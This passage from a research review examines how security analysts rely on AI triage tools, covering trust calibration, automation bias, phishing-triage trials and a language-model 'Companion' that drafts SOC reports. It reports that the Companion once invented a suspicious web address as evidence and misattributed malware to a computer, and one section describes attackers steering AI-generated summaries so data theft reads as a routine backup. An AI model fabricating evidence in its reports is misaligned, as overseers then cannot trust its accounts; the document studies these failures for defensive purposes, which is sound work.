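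*Adaptive Cyber Deception* (Cranford, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2020) reports a further experiment, with 99 players, that is harder to explain in this way. Every ten turns, the software used each player's history to decide whether to give only true warnings for a while, to restore belief in them. During those periods, attacking after a warning always lost points. Players attacked less than under the fixed scheme, but the defender's score improved only marginally, because fewer bluffs gave players more safe chances to attack. About 44% of players attacked on at least 95% of turns, even though the software gave them almost only true warnings. Many of them later reported that they had ignored the warnings.

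These experiments suggest that a company should not count on published odds to deter people. They provide less evidence about whether secrecy would work better, because every group saw how often the analysts watched each computer. The players were also online workers making rapid attempts for small payments, while a real intruder may make only a few attempts and has much more to lose.

### What attackers see of a defence's actions

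A defence's actions disclose information even if the company publishes nothing. A thief whose laptop loses its connection knows at once that something has detected the transfer. *Modeling Observability in Adaptive Systems to Defend Against Advanced Persistent Threats* (Kinneer, Wagner and colleagues, 2019), a paper from the Carnegie Mellon project, includes this effect in a game that models an intruder who stays in a network for a long time. In the game, the attacker has some probability of noticing each defensive measure.

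The defender can try to evict the intruder immediately, wait, or use a measure that reveals more about the intruder's methods. Eviction fails if it doesn't suit those methods, and an intruder who survives an attempt or notices such a measure becomes much harder to remove. For example, investigators of a breach at the US Office of Personnel Management at first left the malware in place and only slowed its outgoing traffic, because missing a single remote-access tool could have let the attackers return.

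In the main example, the intruder may be a spy or a criminal gang, and there is a 30% chance that nobody has broken in. Intruders can use a stealthy method, which the defender has a 10% chance of recognising at each step, or a basic one, which it has a 90% chance of recognising. When the spy and the gang are equally likely, the defender should evict immediately 33% of the time if attackers do not know its policy, and 26% of the time if they do. The rest of the time, it should wait and evict only if it recognises the method. The two policies are similar enough that a defender may be able to find one that works whether or not attackers know it.

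Attackers' knowledge of the policy matters more for some design choices, such as how many decoy systems to build. The researchers also calculated the best number for the defender, up to a limit of 17. If attackers know the policy, the defender should always build all 17. If they do not, the defender should build all 17 when the spy's probability is below about 65%, and none when it is above that.

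The calculated policies improved the defender's result by 20% to 32% compared with choosing among all actions with equal probability. That baseline is easy to beat, and the figures rest on invented values and attackers who always play optimally. The model is more useful for showing what a safe explanation might look like. Garlan and Schmerl reported in 2019 that the team used decision trees to explain how the best strategy depends on the circumstances. For example, the less likely it is that anyone has broken in, the longer the defence should wait and gather information. An operator can use this explanation, and it does not reveal which action will be randomly chosen next.

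### Explanations and trait levels as targets

Attackers may try to influence explanations as well as read them. Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that attackers can target the gap between what a system does and what people understand about it. They can target how software interprets its instructions, the evidence it produces or relies on, the authority people have given it, or the understanding of the people who supervise it.

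If operators approve actions based on generated summaries, an attacker may try to influence what a summary includes or leaves out. The summary might then describe data theft as a routine backup. Fluent writing makes this more dangerous because it can distract a reviewer from missing evidence. An attacker can also act when operators have too many alerts to read any explanation carefully.

A trait level creates a similar opening. An attacker could keep the laptop defence wary by repeatedly causing minor alarms, so that it isolated nine in ten laptops making large transfers instead of six in ten. Staff might then press the company to relax it. An attacker could instead stay quiet until the defence stopped being wary, much as a hijacked laptop can slowly build up a trust score. An attacker who can see the label can check whether either method is working. Operators are better protected if the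 screen also gives the cause, such as "wary since 09:10, after five failed log-ins to one account", because they can investigate those log-ins.

Dykstra recommends that explanations point to evidence people can inspect independently, and that the software taking an action not control the evidence about it. A second language model adds little protection if it has the same prompts, tools and data as the one it checks. Dykstra supports these recommendations with argument and worked examples, but does not measure how often attacks succeed.

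### Who sees what, and when

Full disclosure to everyone may be unsafe, and most people do not need it. Dykstra proposes giving each role the information it needs for its own decisions. For the laptop defence, a company might divide the information like this:

| Reader | While the case is open | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | The action, a brief reason and how to appeal | The policy, and whether chance decided the outcome |
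| Operator | The policy, the current state and the evidence | The draw |
| Auditor | Nothing, unless they need to intervene | The complete record |

Of the usual remedies, only disclosure by role helps an operator during Wednesday's transfer. But an attacker who takes over an operator's account sees what the operator sees. The company can limit the damage by having the software draw each number only when it makes a decision, so that no screen or file contains the next number.

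Delayed disclosure suits employees and auditors better. If the draws are independent, an attacker can't use yesterday's number to predict today's, so the company can release each number as soon as the defence has acted. Information about the state stays useful to an attacker for longer. A risk value that halves every six hours takes a day to fall to a sixteenth of its level, so the company might wait at least that long before releasing it. Some details, such as the exact rule that detected the theft, could help an attacker for years, so the company might only ever show them to auditors.

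A replay log lets an engineer or auditor reproduce a decision. To make this possible, the log needs to record the inputs, state, policy version and random draw. As Dykstra recommends, it should also record the assumptions, the alternatives that the software rejected and the authority under which the software acted. The log should not contain a seed that is still in use. Software often calculates a series of random numbers from one seed, so anyone who reads the seed may be able to calculate future draws.

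An employee may still suspect that the company singled them out and invented the draw later. To rule this out, the company could choose a long random number in advance and publish its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can practically recover the number. After the decision, the company would release the number, and the employee could check that it matched the hash. But because the number has to exist before the decision, an intruder might steal it.

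Replaying a decision shows only that the action followed from the recorded inputs and policy. If an attacker falsified the inputs, the replay would reproduce the same mistake. Attackers may also alter the log, so the company should keep it on a separate system where the defence can add entries but cannot change or delete them.

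## Calibrated reliance and how experiments measure it

An operator who can see a defence's policy, state and evidence may still accept a bad decision or overrule a good one. Engineers and psychologists studied both mistakes long before security tools used AI. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes pilots who trusted an autopilot and did not take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost some of the benefits of automation.

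Calibrated reliance avoids both over-reliance, which is accepting a tool's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this bias leads to two kinds of error. An operator makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, such as advice to isolate a harmless laptop, and an error of omission by missing an attack that the tool did not flag.

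### Why a trust questionnaire is not enough

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so measuring one does not measure the other. In Lee and See's account, an operator's beliefs about a tool shape trust, and trust shapes what the operator intends to do, but workload, self-confidence or lack of time can still change what the operator does. For example, an operator who trusts a defence may still check every verdict because the company requires it.

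A trust questionnaire also doesn't measure the tool's capability. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, so a trust score of 70 out of 100 may be too high for a poor tool and too low for an excellent one. They add that trust should have good resolution, meaning it changes noticeably when the tool's capability does, and specificity, meaning it applies to particular functions. For example, an operator might reasonably trust a defence to judge emails but not to isolate servers.

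Even perfectly accurate trust does not guarantee calibrated reliance. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) cites experiments in which people who learned that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time followed it at about the same rate. This matching reduces accuracy if people cannot tell true alarms from false ones. When 75% of alarms are true, someone who follows 75% of them at random makes the right choice 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time. Someone who follows every alarm would be right 75% of the time, despite accepting every false one. To do better, the operator needs a way to check individual alarms.

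### Two operators with the same tool

Suppose a tool judges whether each of 100 alerts is malicious, and 80 of its verdicts are right. Operators A and B each review all 100 verdicts and accept or reject each one. Since there are only two possible answers, an operator who rejects a wrong verdict gets the right answer.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 64 |
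| Wrong verdicts accepted, out of 20 | 14 | 4 |
| Final accuracy | 76 + 6 = 82% | 64 + 16 = 80% |
| Over-reliance (share of wrong verdicts accepted) | 70% | 20% |
| Under-reliance (share of right verdicts rejected) | 5% | 20% |

A has the higher final accuracy because A usually agrees with the tool, and right verdicts are four times as common as wrong ones. B is much better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. But final accuracy cannot distinguish B from an operator who accepts all 100 verdicts without checking them, because both score 80%.

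Whether A or B is better for the company depends on what the verdicts were. Suppose a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, and all 100 verdicts were "harmless". Every wrong verdict the operators accept is a missed attack, and every right one they reject is a false alarm. A's mistakes cost 14 × 10 + 4 = 144, and B's cost 4 × 10 + 16 = 56. If all 100 verdicts were "malicious", accepting a wrong one would be a false alarm and rejecting a right one would be a missed attack, so A's mistakes would cost 14 + 4 × 10 = 54 and B's 4 + 16 × 10 = 164. Researchers therefore need to report how often people accept right and wrong verdicts, separately for "harmless" and "malicious".

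### Consistency and reliability

In this research, a tool is reliable if its verdicts are usually right, and consistent if it gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same case. A tool can have either quality without the other. One that calls every alert harmless is perfectly consistent but misses every attack. One that has a 90% chance of being right about any alert, independently on each run, is fairly reliable, but two runs on the same alert disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

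An operator who has seen the second tool contradict itself may mistakenly trust it less than the first. The operator may also rerun the first tool and treat the repeated answer as confirmation, although it adds no evidence. Agreement between two runs of the second tool does add evidence, because runs that agree are right about 99% of the time (0.81 ÷ 0.82).

### Analysts with and without the verdict

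The strongest evidence about security analysts comes from a randomised trial of a Microsoft AI agent that judges suspicious emails. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, gave 167 professional analysts 25 real emails each, all reported by Microsoft employees. One group of 52 worked without the agent, and another of 56 saw its verdicts and could open its written reasons. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono, who works for Microsoft, planted two in each queue: a malicious email with the verdict "harmless" and a harmless one with the verdict "malicious". Each wrong verdict came with a false justification that did not obviously conflict with the email.

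| The agent's verdict | Same answer from analysts who saw the verdict | Same answer from analysts who did not |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Harmless", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Harmless", wrong | 46% | 17% |

The group without the agent provides a baseline that the example of operators A and B lacks. Of the analysts who saw a wrong "malicious" verdict, 54% accepted it, but 48% of those who never saw it made the same mistake, and the difference could easily be chance. Without that baseline, analysts would seem to be relying on the verdict far too much. The wrong "harmless" verdict had a clear effect, raising the share of analysts who missed the malicious email by 29 percentage points.

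Those analysts were not necessarily careless. Bono had told them that the agent's "harmless" verdicts were right 95% of the time. Part of their pay depended on speed and on a score that gave 4 points for each malicious email they identified and 1 point for each harmless one. An analyst who could not decide from the email itself would score 0.95 points on average by accepting a "harmless" verdict and 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 by rejecting it. Rejecting would score higher on average only if a malicious email were worth more than 19 times as many points as a harmless one.

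The verdicts also helped analysts considerably. The rates in the table imply that, in an average queue, analysts with the agent wrongly flagged 3.2 harmless emails instead of 7.1 and found 4.06 of the 5 malicious ones, compared with 4.11 for analysts without it.

Bono concludes that the agent should close the emails it judges harmless, because analysts add little by reviewing them. Under that arrangement, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute if the agent made no errors, and 3.1 times as many under more pessimistic assumptions. But analysts caught 83% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly judged harmless when they did not see its verdict. A company could therefore let the agent close most emails and have analysts check a sample of the closed ones without seeing the verdict.

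The trial has two main limits. First, each analyst was given only one planted error of each kind. Second, the agent also sorted the queue, so the wrongly cleared email was always among the last 20, while the group without the agent saw its emails in random order. Analysts may have missed the email partly because they expected nothing malicious so late in the queue. A third group of 59 saw the sorted queue without verdicts, and their results could show how much the order mattered, but the published comparison of errors omits them.

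*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Many of the studies that found a bias had used online workers, and the evidence was much weaker when experts worked on realistic tasks. But Bono's participants were professionals doing a familiar task, and one kind of wrong verdict still misled many of them, which complicates the view that automation bias mainly affects people with no stake in the task. The effort needed to correct a verdict may be part of the reason they were misled. In an experiment with 2,784 people described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

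### False alarms and unequal costs

Layman and Roden tested how false alarms affect triage. They analysed the answers of 51 volunteers from a US university, who played junior analysts and judged 50 alarms each. The alarms were for "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two cities in less time than anyone could travel between them. Half the alarms were false in one group's set, and 86% in the other's. Nobody was told the rate or given feedback during the main task.

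Both groups escalated most of the real attacks, with medians of 83% and 86%. The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer, and a median of 33% of its escalations were correct, compared with 80% in the other group. Layman and Roden suggest that cutting false alarms to 50% would make analysts substantially more accurate.

Most of that difference in precision may come from the second group seeing more false alarms. On average, the first group escalated 78% of real attacks and, judging by its precision, about 20% of false alarms. People who escalated at the same rates but faced 7 real attacks and 43 false alarms would escalate about 5.5 of the attacks and 8.4 of the false alarms. Only 39% of their escalations would be correct, close to the second group's average of 42%. The extra false alarms slowed people down, but there is little sign that they made anyone's judgement worse.

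The experiment could also have missed a moderate drop in detection rates. The second group's queue contained only seven real attacks, so each missed attack lowered a participant's detection rate by 14 percentage points. Real attacks are also far rarer in most SOCs than in this experiment. Layman and Roden cite an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people were worse at detecting malicious emails when those emails were rarer, and markedly worse when only 1% were malicious.

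Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, argue that tools should connect their confidence scores to the unequal costs of misses and false alarms. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, closing it costs p × C(miss) on average, and escalating it costs (1 − p) × C(false alarm). The analyst should escalate when the first cost is at least as large as the second, which happens when

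p ≥ C(false alarm) ÷ (C(false alarm) + C(miss)).

If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating an alert is a 1/11 probability of attack, or about 9%. An analyst who sees "15% likely to be an attack" might naturally close the alert, although escalating it would do less harm on average.

Their proposed screen shows a corrected probability, a label for uncertainty and a recommendation based on the threshold. In a simulation, it greatly reduced the total cost of errors compared with a screen that showed uncorrected scores. No people took part in the simulation, which assumed that analysts with the ordinary screen would escalate only alerts that scored at least 70%, and that analysts with the new screen would always follow its recommendation. It therefore shows that 9% is a better threshold than 70% when misses have a high cost, which already follows from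 the formula, but it does not show whether the screen would change what analysts do. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a study with human participants but have not yet run it. The design of the screen also includes a safety rule that escalates alerts scoring between 45% and 55% even if they fall below the threshold. This rule has no effect when the threshold is 9%, because all of those alerts are already above it.

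### How trust changes during a session

A single questionnaire at the end of an experiment cannot show how trust developed. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang asked 130 people (average age 22.6) to rate their trust in an automated threat detector after each of 100 trials. In each ten-second trial, participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle in the centre of a screen while the detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" about four drone photographs. They could check the photographs only by leaving the joystick task. After every trial, they learned whether the detector had been right.

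The researchers modelled each person's trust as α ÷ (α + β), adding a fixed amount to α after each success by the detector and a fixed amount to β after each failure. Some systems calculate machine trust similarly, by counting a device's good and bad acts, but here the formula describes operator trust. The researchers then sorted participants by their average trust and by how well the model fitted them.

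| Pattern | People | Followed the detector without checking | Checked the photographs | Detection score, out of 500 | Total score, out of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 42% | 51% | 387 | 1,082 |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 18% | 78% | 402 | 963 |
| Oscillators | 14 | 40% | 54% | 375 | 1,087 |

The Bayesian decision makers gave successes and failures similar weight. Disbelievers started with low trust and weighted a failure about 15 times as heavily as a success. If the detector was right in 66 trials and wrong in 34, the average fitted values would put trust at 0.66 for Bayesian decision makers and 0.15 for disbelievers. The oscillators' ratings swung too widely for the model to fit.

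The first group's trust was therefore close to the detector's actual success rate, which is what Lee and See mean by good calibration. The experiment does not show whether the group's reliance was also calibrated, because Chung and Yang counted how often people followed the detector without separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones. The disbelievers' extra checking did not significantly improve their detection score, and it lowered their score on the joystick task.

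The researchers varied the detector's overall reliability between 62% and 70% by changing only how often threats appeared, from 10% of trials to 50%. In every version, the detector caught 80% of threats and raised a false alarm in 40% of safe trials. In the 62% version, 18% of "Danger" verdicts were right, compared with 96% of "Clear" verdicts. In the 70% version, the figures were 67% and 75%. A participant in the 62% version had good reason to check "Danger" verdicts and accept "Clear" ones, but a single rating of trust in the detector could not record that difference.

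An AI tool's early errors may have a lasting effect on how much people rely on it. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, observed people triaging alerts in a simulated SOC with an AI tool that was sometimes misleading. Some participants gradually accepted more of its recommendations, checked less and decided faster, calling their later decisions "obvious". Others met a misleading recommendation early and kept overriding the tool even after it improved. Participants, including some who had been sceptical, were also more likely to accept recommendations worded assertively.

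These findings are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. The paper does not report the number of participants or any statistical tests, and some participants were not professional analysts. It also compares people who encountered an early error with people who did not, yet it states that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order and the same behaviour from the tool. If so, everyone encountered the same early errors, and some participants may have stayed sceptical because they noticed the errors or were more suspicious to begin with. A better test would randomly assign people to see the same errors at the start or at the end.

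### Which explanations help

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation for an AI tool's recommendations about security alerts. The 24 participants, half analysts and half graduate students with a background in security, each judged four alerts with every style. One of the styles, a hybrid, showed a confidence bar and let the user open a short written reason.

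| | Confidence display | Written reason | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Reported workload, out of 100 | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| "Trust calibration", out of 100 | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Decisions changed after reading | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

The hybrid display led to significantly better decisions than the confidence display or the written reason alone, but its advantage over counterfactuals could be due to chance. Counterfactuals took the most time and effort. Every group had an explanation, so the study cannot show whether any of the four styles was better than none.

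The "trust calibration" row comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation, so a higher number means only that people reported more trust. To measure calibration, Rajhans would have had to report how often the tool was wrong and how often people followed it when it was. Rajhans calls the decisions people changed with the hybrid display "justified", but counts any change made after reading the explanation, whether or not the new answer was right. Rajhans also reports that novices tended to trust written reasons too much, but gives no figure. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, advises caution because the sample was small.

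Decisions can improve without an increase in trust. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant that had learned from simulated analysts to pick out the information most relevant to an alert. It shows evidence for and against each type of attack but does not recommend an answer. Thirteen people, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system, classified four alerts with all the available information and four with only the assistant's selection. With the selection, their accuracy rose from 65.4% to 86.5% and their average time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds, but their average trust in the explanations fell slightly, from 5.23 to 4.95. A team that judged the assistant by its trust score might therefore have rejected it.

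Most of the gain came from one category of alert. Participants made 52 decisions in each condition, and the assistant's selection raised the number of correct ones from 34 to 45. Seven of the 11 extra correct answers were for harmless activity that looked like an attack, which nobody had classified correctly without the assistant. When participants could switch between the selection and the full information, accuracy fell back to 65.4%. That condition always came last, so tiredness may have contributed. Singh and colleagues plan to test the assistant with professional analysts.

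Two larger studies tested explanations in phishing warnings on computer users. Among the 150 participants in *Explain, Don’t Just Warn!* (2025), those who saw explained warnings identified phishing more accurately and reported more trust in the warnings than those who saw generic ones. Among the 750 participants in *Can Large Language Models Improve Phishing Defense?* (2025), explanations that listed suspicious features worked better for real phishing, while counterfactual explanations reduced false positives. If the same is true of analysts, listing suspicious features would mainly keep them from dismissing correct alerts, and counterfactual explanations would mainly keep them from accepting wrong ones. A SOC would then choose between the two styles based on which mistake does it more harm.

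Explanations can also increase over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* reviews research which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the tool's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. For example, an analyst can check the explanation "The address belongs to the backup provider" in seconds by looking up the address, but checking "The traffic is consistent with normal business activity" would take as long as a full investigation. Asking people to decide before they see the tool's answer also reduces over-reliance, but they then have to examine every case themselves, which loses much of the time that automation saves.

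### Tools that vary at random

None of these security experiments tested how people respond when a tool gives different verdicts on the same case. Chung and Yang did not study repeated cases, though they randomised the order of the detector's successes and failures so participants could not predict the next error. Bono chose the planted errors at random, and Rajhans used a fixed template to keep the recommendations consistent. The closest evidence comes from the assembly-line experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which online workers judged imaginary objects and some of the AI's errors were random.

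The usual measures also do not suit a defence that randomises. If its policy is to isolate 80% of laptops that make large transfers, it will sometimes allow a theft while working as designed. A researcher who scored that as a wrong decision would credit the operator for overriding it, but repeated overrides can ruin the policy. In the two-server example, an operator may have a good reason each time they cancel an inspection of the less valuable server. But if they cancel every one, the defence always inspects the same server, and an attacker who notices can safely attack the other. For such a defence, calibrated reliance means leaving individual random choices alone and stepping in when the defence departs from its policy or the policy is bad.

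Researchers could test how inconsistent verdicts affect reliance by comparing two versions of a tool that are each right on 80% of alerts. One version would always give the same verdict on a repeated alert, and the other would sometimes change it. Two groups of analysts would each use one version and see some alerts twice, a few hours apart, while a third group would judge the same alerts without a tool. If analysts rejected more correct verdicts from the inconsistent version, inconsistency alone would have caused under-reliance. If they also caught more of its errors, the changed verdicts would have prompted useful checks.

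## How analysts rely on automated tools at work

Studies of real SOCs are weak evidence about calibrated reliance, because nobody knows the right answer to many of the alerts and analysts can often ignore a tool that slows them down. In an experiment, researchers can plant a wrong verdict and count how many people accept it. Studies of real SOCs do show which parts of a tool's output analysts use, which they check and which they never open.

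### Explanations that analysts seldom opened

*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example from Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the US Department of Energy. Researchers added explanations to a malware detector that a team of eleven analysts already used. The detector classified PDF files and macros (small programs inside documents) as malicious, benign or uncertain. The new tool used a form of SHAP, the feature-attribution method, to list the ten features of a file that had most affected the verdict. Red bars marked features typical of malware, and green bars those typical of harmless files. The software recorded whether analysts opened the list, so the researchers did not have to interrupt them.

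The researchers collected data for 36 days before they introduced the tool and 43 days afterwards. In that time the detector raised 2,834 alerts, and the analysts promoted 17 of them to "events" that needed deeper investigation. Analysts opened an older explanation display for 2 of 9 events before the change and the new one for 2 of 8 afterwards. The researchers also sent all eleven analysts a questionnaire about trust, and one replied.

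Part of the problem was that the detector's verdict appeared in the dashboard where analysts recorded their conclusions, while the explanation was in an expandable menu in another program. The researchers held a one-day training session to make up for this, but some analysts missed the session and later gave that as their reason for not using the tool.

Nyre-Yu and colleagues also concluded that they had been wrong in their main assumption, that analysts would triage better if they understood how the detector reached its result. Other software automatically blocks easily recognised malware, so analysts mostly see hard cases, on which several accurate detectors may disagree. Working out how one detector reached its result takes time and doesn't show which detector is right. Looking at the suspicious file is often quicker.

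The researchers also suggest that the analysts already trusted the detector enough not to question it. This may be true, but analysts who distrusted the detector and ignored its verdicts would also have left the explanation closed, as would analysts who didn't know the explanation was there.

The sample is too small to show whether the new tool changed anything. Analysts opened the explanation in two of eight events, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 65%. Events in which they opened it took an average of 85 minutes to close before the change and 724 minutes after, but each average comes from only two events, and one of the later two stayed open for almost a day.

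The study is even weaker evidence about accuracy. According to its abstract, the explanations did not improve the accuracy of analysts' decisions, but the study measured only whether analysts agreed with the detector. In the four events where analysts opened an explanation, they agreed with the detector three times, and the detector was uncertain the fourth time. The analysis also leaves out the 2,817 alerts that analysts did not promote, which would include any real attack that an analyst dismissed because of a misleading explanation.

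The team's claim about trust also changed. *Considerations for Deploying xAI Tools in the Wild* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2021), an earlier account of the same deployment, reported that the explanations had increased trust. The 2022 paper says only that the team intended them to, and one questionnaire can't support a stronger claim.

### The people who wanted explanations

The team found that the model maintainers, who train the detector and monitor its performance, were more interested. They look for wrong verdicts and borderline cases, work out the right answers, and decide whether to add the cases to the training data. Maintainers have a reason to ask why the detector made a mistake, whereas an analyst with a queue of alerts mainly needs to know whether a file is dangerous.

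Nyre-Yu and colleagues interviewed three maintainers for an hour each. All three said the display did not show how confident the detector was, which was the most important item after the verdict. Some feature names, such as "pdf text keyword view", would mean little to anyone who had not worked on the model. Another suggestion was to show what had triggered each feature, since analysts had to open other programs to find the relevant part of an email or PDF. Similarly, the laptop's operator would learn less from a bar labelled "new destination" than from the log entry containing the address.

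The interviews also revealed a possible feedback loop. The main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the detector's, but the analysts tended to agree with the detector. If a maintainer treated that agreement as independent confirmation, the team could train the detector on its own mistakes. Maintainers sometimes repeat an analysis themselves, which partly protects against this.

### A companion that drafts the report

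The Sandia tool explained a verdict that analysts already had, while a newer system does much of the investigation for them. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is based on 14 months in the SOC of a large university, where two doctoral students from the University of South Florida worked shifts as junior analysts. Most of the other analysts were also students.

Each alert arrives as a ticket, which an analyst has to investigate and close with a written report. The researchers noticed that analysts spent much of a shift copying an address from one program into another and waiting for the result. They built a language-model agent, the Companion, to do this work:

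1. The analyst gives the Companion a ticket number.
2. The Companion searches the SOC's logs and looks up outside addresses in threat databases. It also tries to find out which device and person were involved.
3. It drafts a report with a verdict, supporting evidence and a recommended action.
4. The analyst reads the draft, asks for changes if necessary, and files a final report.

The Companion can read the SOC's systems but cannot change them, so it cannot isolate a laptop, for example. It runs on a small open model inside the SOC, which keeps sensitive data off other companies' servers.

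Other analysts could use the Companion during the last four months of the fieldwork. The researchers compared its drafts with the final reports on 108 tickets from six analysts, three of whom accounted for 100 of the tickets. Analysts reused all or part of the draft's text in 98 tickets (91%). They kept its verdict in 72 (67%) and its recommendation in 74 (69%).

Analysts seldom made moderate edits. A report written from scratch would have a textual similarity to the draft of around 50%, because both mention the same addresses and alerts. Of the final reports, 59 scored at least 95% and 28 scored below 75%. In the other 34 tickets, analysts replaced the recommended action with "no action" but still reused most of the text. They were using the draft as a record of the investigation and deciding for themselves how to respond.

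### Which verdicts the analysts changed

The verdicts show a clear pattern:

| Companion's verdict | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 tickets) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 tickets) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, and 34 of those changes made the verdict less serious. They never changed a benign one.

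Analysts made some of these changes using information that the Companion did not have. Of the 26 tickets that went from uncertain to benign, 15 involved a service that lets people reach a private computer from the internet. The Companion rated these tickets uncertain because attackers use the service to control machines they have broken into. The analysts knew that students at the university often set up such connections for ordinary reasons. This is a good reason to expect most of these alerts to be harmless, but it does not help analysts identify the rare harmful one.

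In those 26 tickets the analysts also deleted the Companion's statement that it was uncertain. An analyst who has resolved the doubt no longer needs that statement, but a colleague who later investigates the same computer will read a confident report with no sign that the evidence once looked ambiguous.

In seven tickets, the Companion's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. Banstola and colleagues regard six of these as judgement calls and one as a clear error. In that case, the alert linked to a known piece of malware as background information, and the Companion reported the malware as if it were on the computer in question.

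The Companion also invented evidence at least once, listing a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. It looked just like the real addresses in the draft, and the analyst discovered the mistake only by asking where the address had come from.

### Why reuse is not calibration

Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease the concern that analysts will trust AI too much. The analysts corrected verdicts, and in 51 tickets they added at least one image of their own, which suggests that they often looked beyond the draft. But the researchers acknowledge that nobody independently investigated the tickets to find out which verdicts were right.

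Without that information, the 67% figure could reflect excellent or terrible reliance. Analysts kept 72 of the Companion's 108 verdicts and changed 36. Suppose 81 of the verdicts were right and 27 were wrong. If the changed verdicts included all 27 wrong ones, analysts accepted no wrong verdicts and rejected only 11% of the right ones. If all 36 changed verdicts were right, analysts accepted every wrong verdict and rejected 44% of the right ones.

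The 38 benign verdicts deserve the most attention, because accepting a wrong one means missing an attack. Wrong benign verdicts were also the errors that most clearly misled professional analysts in Bono's trial with phishing emails. The university study cannot show whether its analysts accepted all 38 because the verdicts were correct or because they checked benign verdicts less carefully.

Use of the Companion was also voluntary, so analysts chose which tickets to give it and may have avoided those it was likely to get wrong. Managers offered it only to more experienced analysts, partly to reduce the risk that errors would go unnoticed. The 91% therefore applies to drafts requested by willing and fairly skilled users. The result might be quite different in a SOC that made everyone use the tool on every alert.

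The same selection affects the estimate that the Companion saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time. One of them closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes and remembered taking 15 minutes by hand. Another took 20.6 minutes, after estimating 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The measured times include interruptions, so they may understate the savings, but nobody timed similar tickets without the Companion.

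Analysts can also reuse more of a draft for reasons unrelated to whether its verdict is correct. They could rewrite the Companion's standing instructions, including the layout of its reports. The median similarity between draft and final report was 98.2% with instructions an analyst had written and 69.8% with the original ones. A draft that already follows an analyst's preferred layout needs less editing.

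### Screenshots of the source

Analysts hardly used the Companion at first. It described its search results in words, and although the descriptions were accurate, analysts were unwilling to put them in their reports. One insisted on repeating every search by hand, which defeated the purpose of the tool.

The researchers then made the Companion open the web page behind each search and attach a screenshot of it. Because the language model could produce only text, it could not have made up the screenshot. Analysts ran three tickets through the Companion in the four weeks before this change and 105 in the roughly nine weeks after it. The final reports for 95 of those 105 tickets kept at least some of the screenshots. In the last four weeks measured, the Companion handled almost half of the SOC's tickets.

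Banstola and colleagues conclude that analysts adopt a tool when they can verify its output without redoing the work. The timing and the example of the analyst who had been repeating the searches support this, but three earlier tickets are too few for a reliable baseline. Adoption could also reflect analysts' growing familiarity with the Companion and the researchers' continued improvements to it.

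Another explanation for the increase is that automatic screenshots saved analysts work, even if they never looked at the images closely. Analysts in this SOC always attached screenshots to their reports, so when a draft had none, they had to visit each page and take the screenshots themselves. To separate the two effects, researchers could record how long analysts spend looking at the screenshots, or occasionally plant one that contradicts the text beside it.

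Screenshots can't reveal every error, even to a careful reader. A screenshot can prove that a threat database listed a file as malware, but not that the file was on the computer. In the ticket where the Companion confused the two, it had looked up the malware in a real database, so a screenshot of the result would have been genuine. Screenshots also don't reveal searches that the Companion never ran. In 12 tickets, analysts noticed that its tools had failed to find details such as who owned a device and added them by hand, but other gaps may have gone unnoticed.

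### What analysts ask a chatbot

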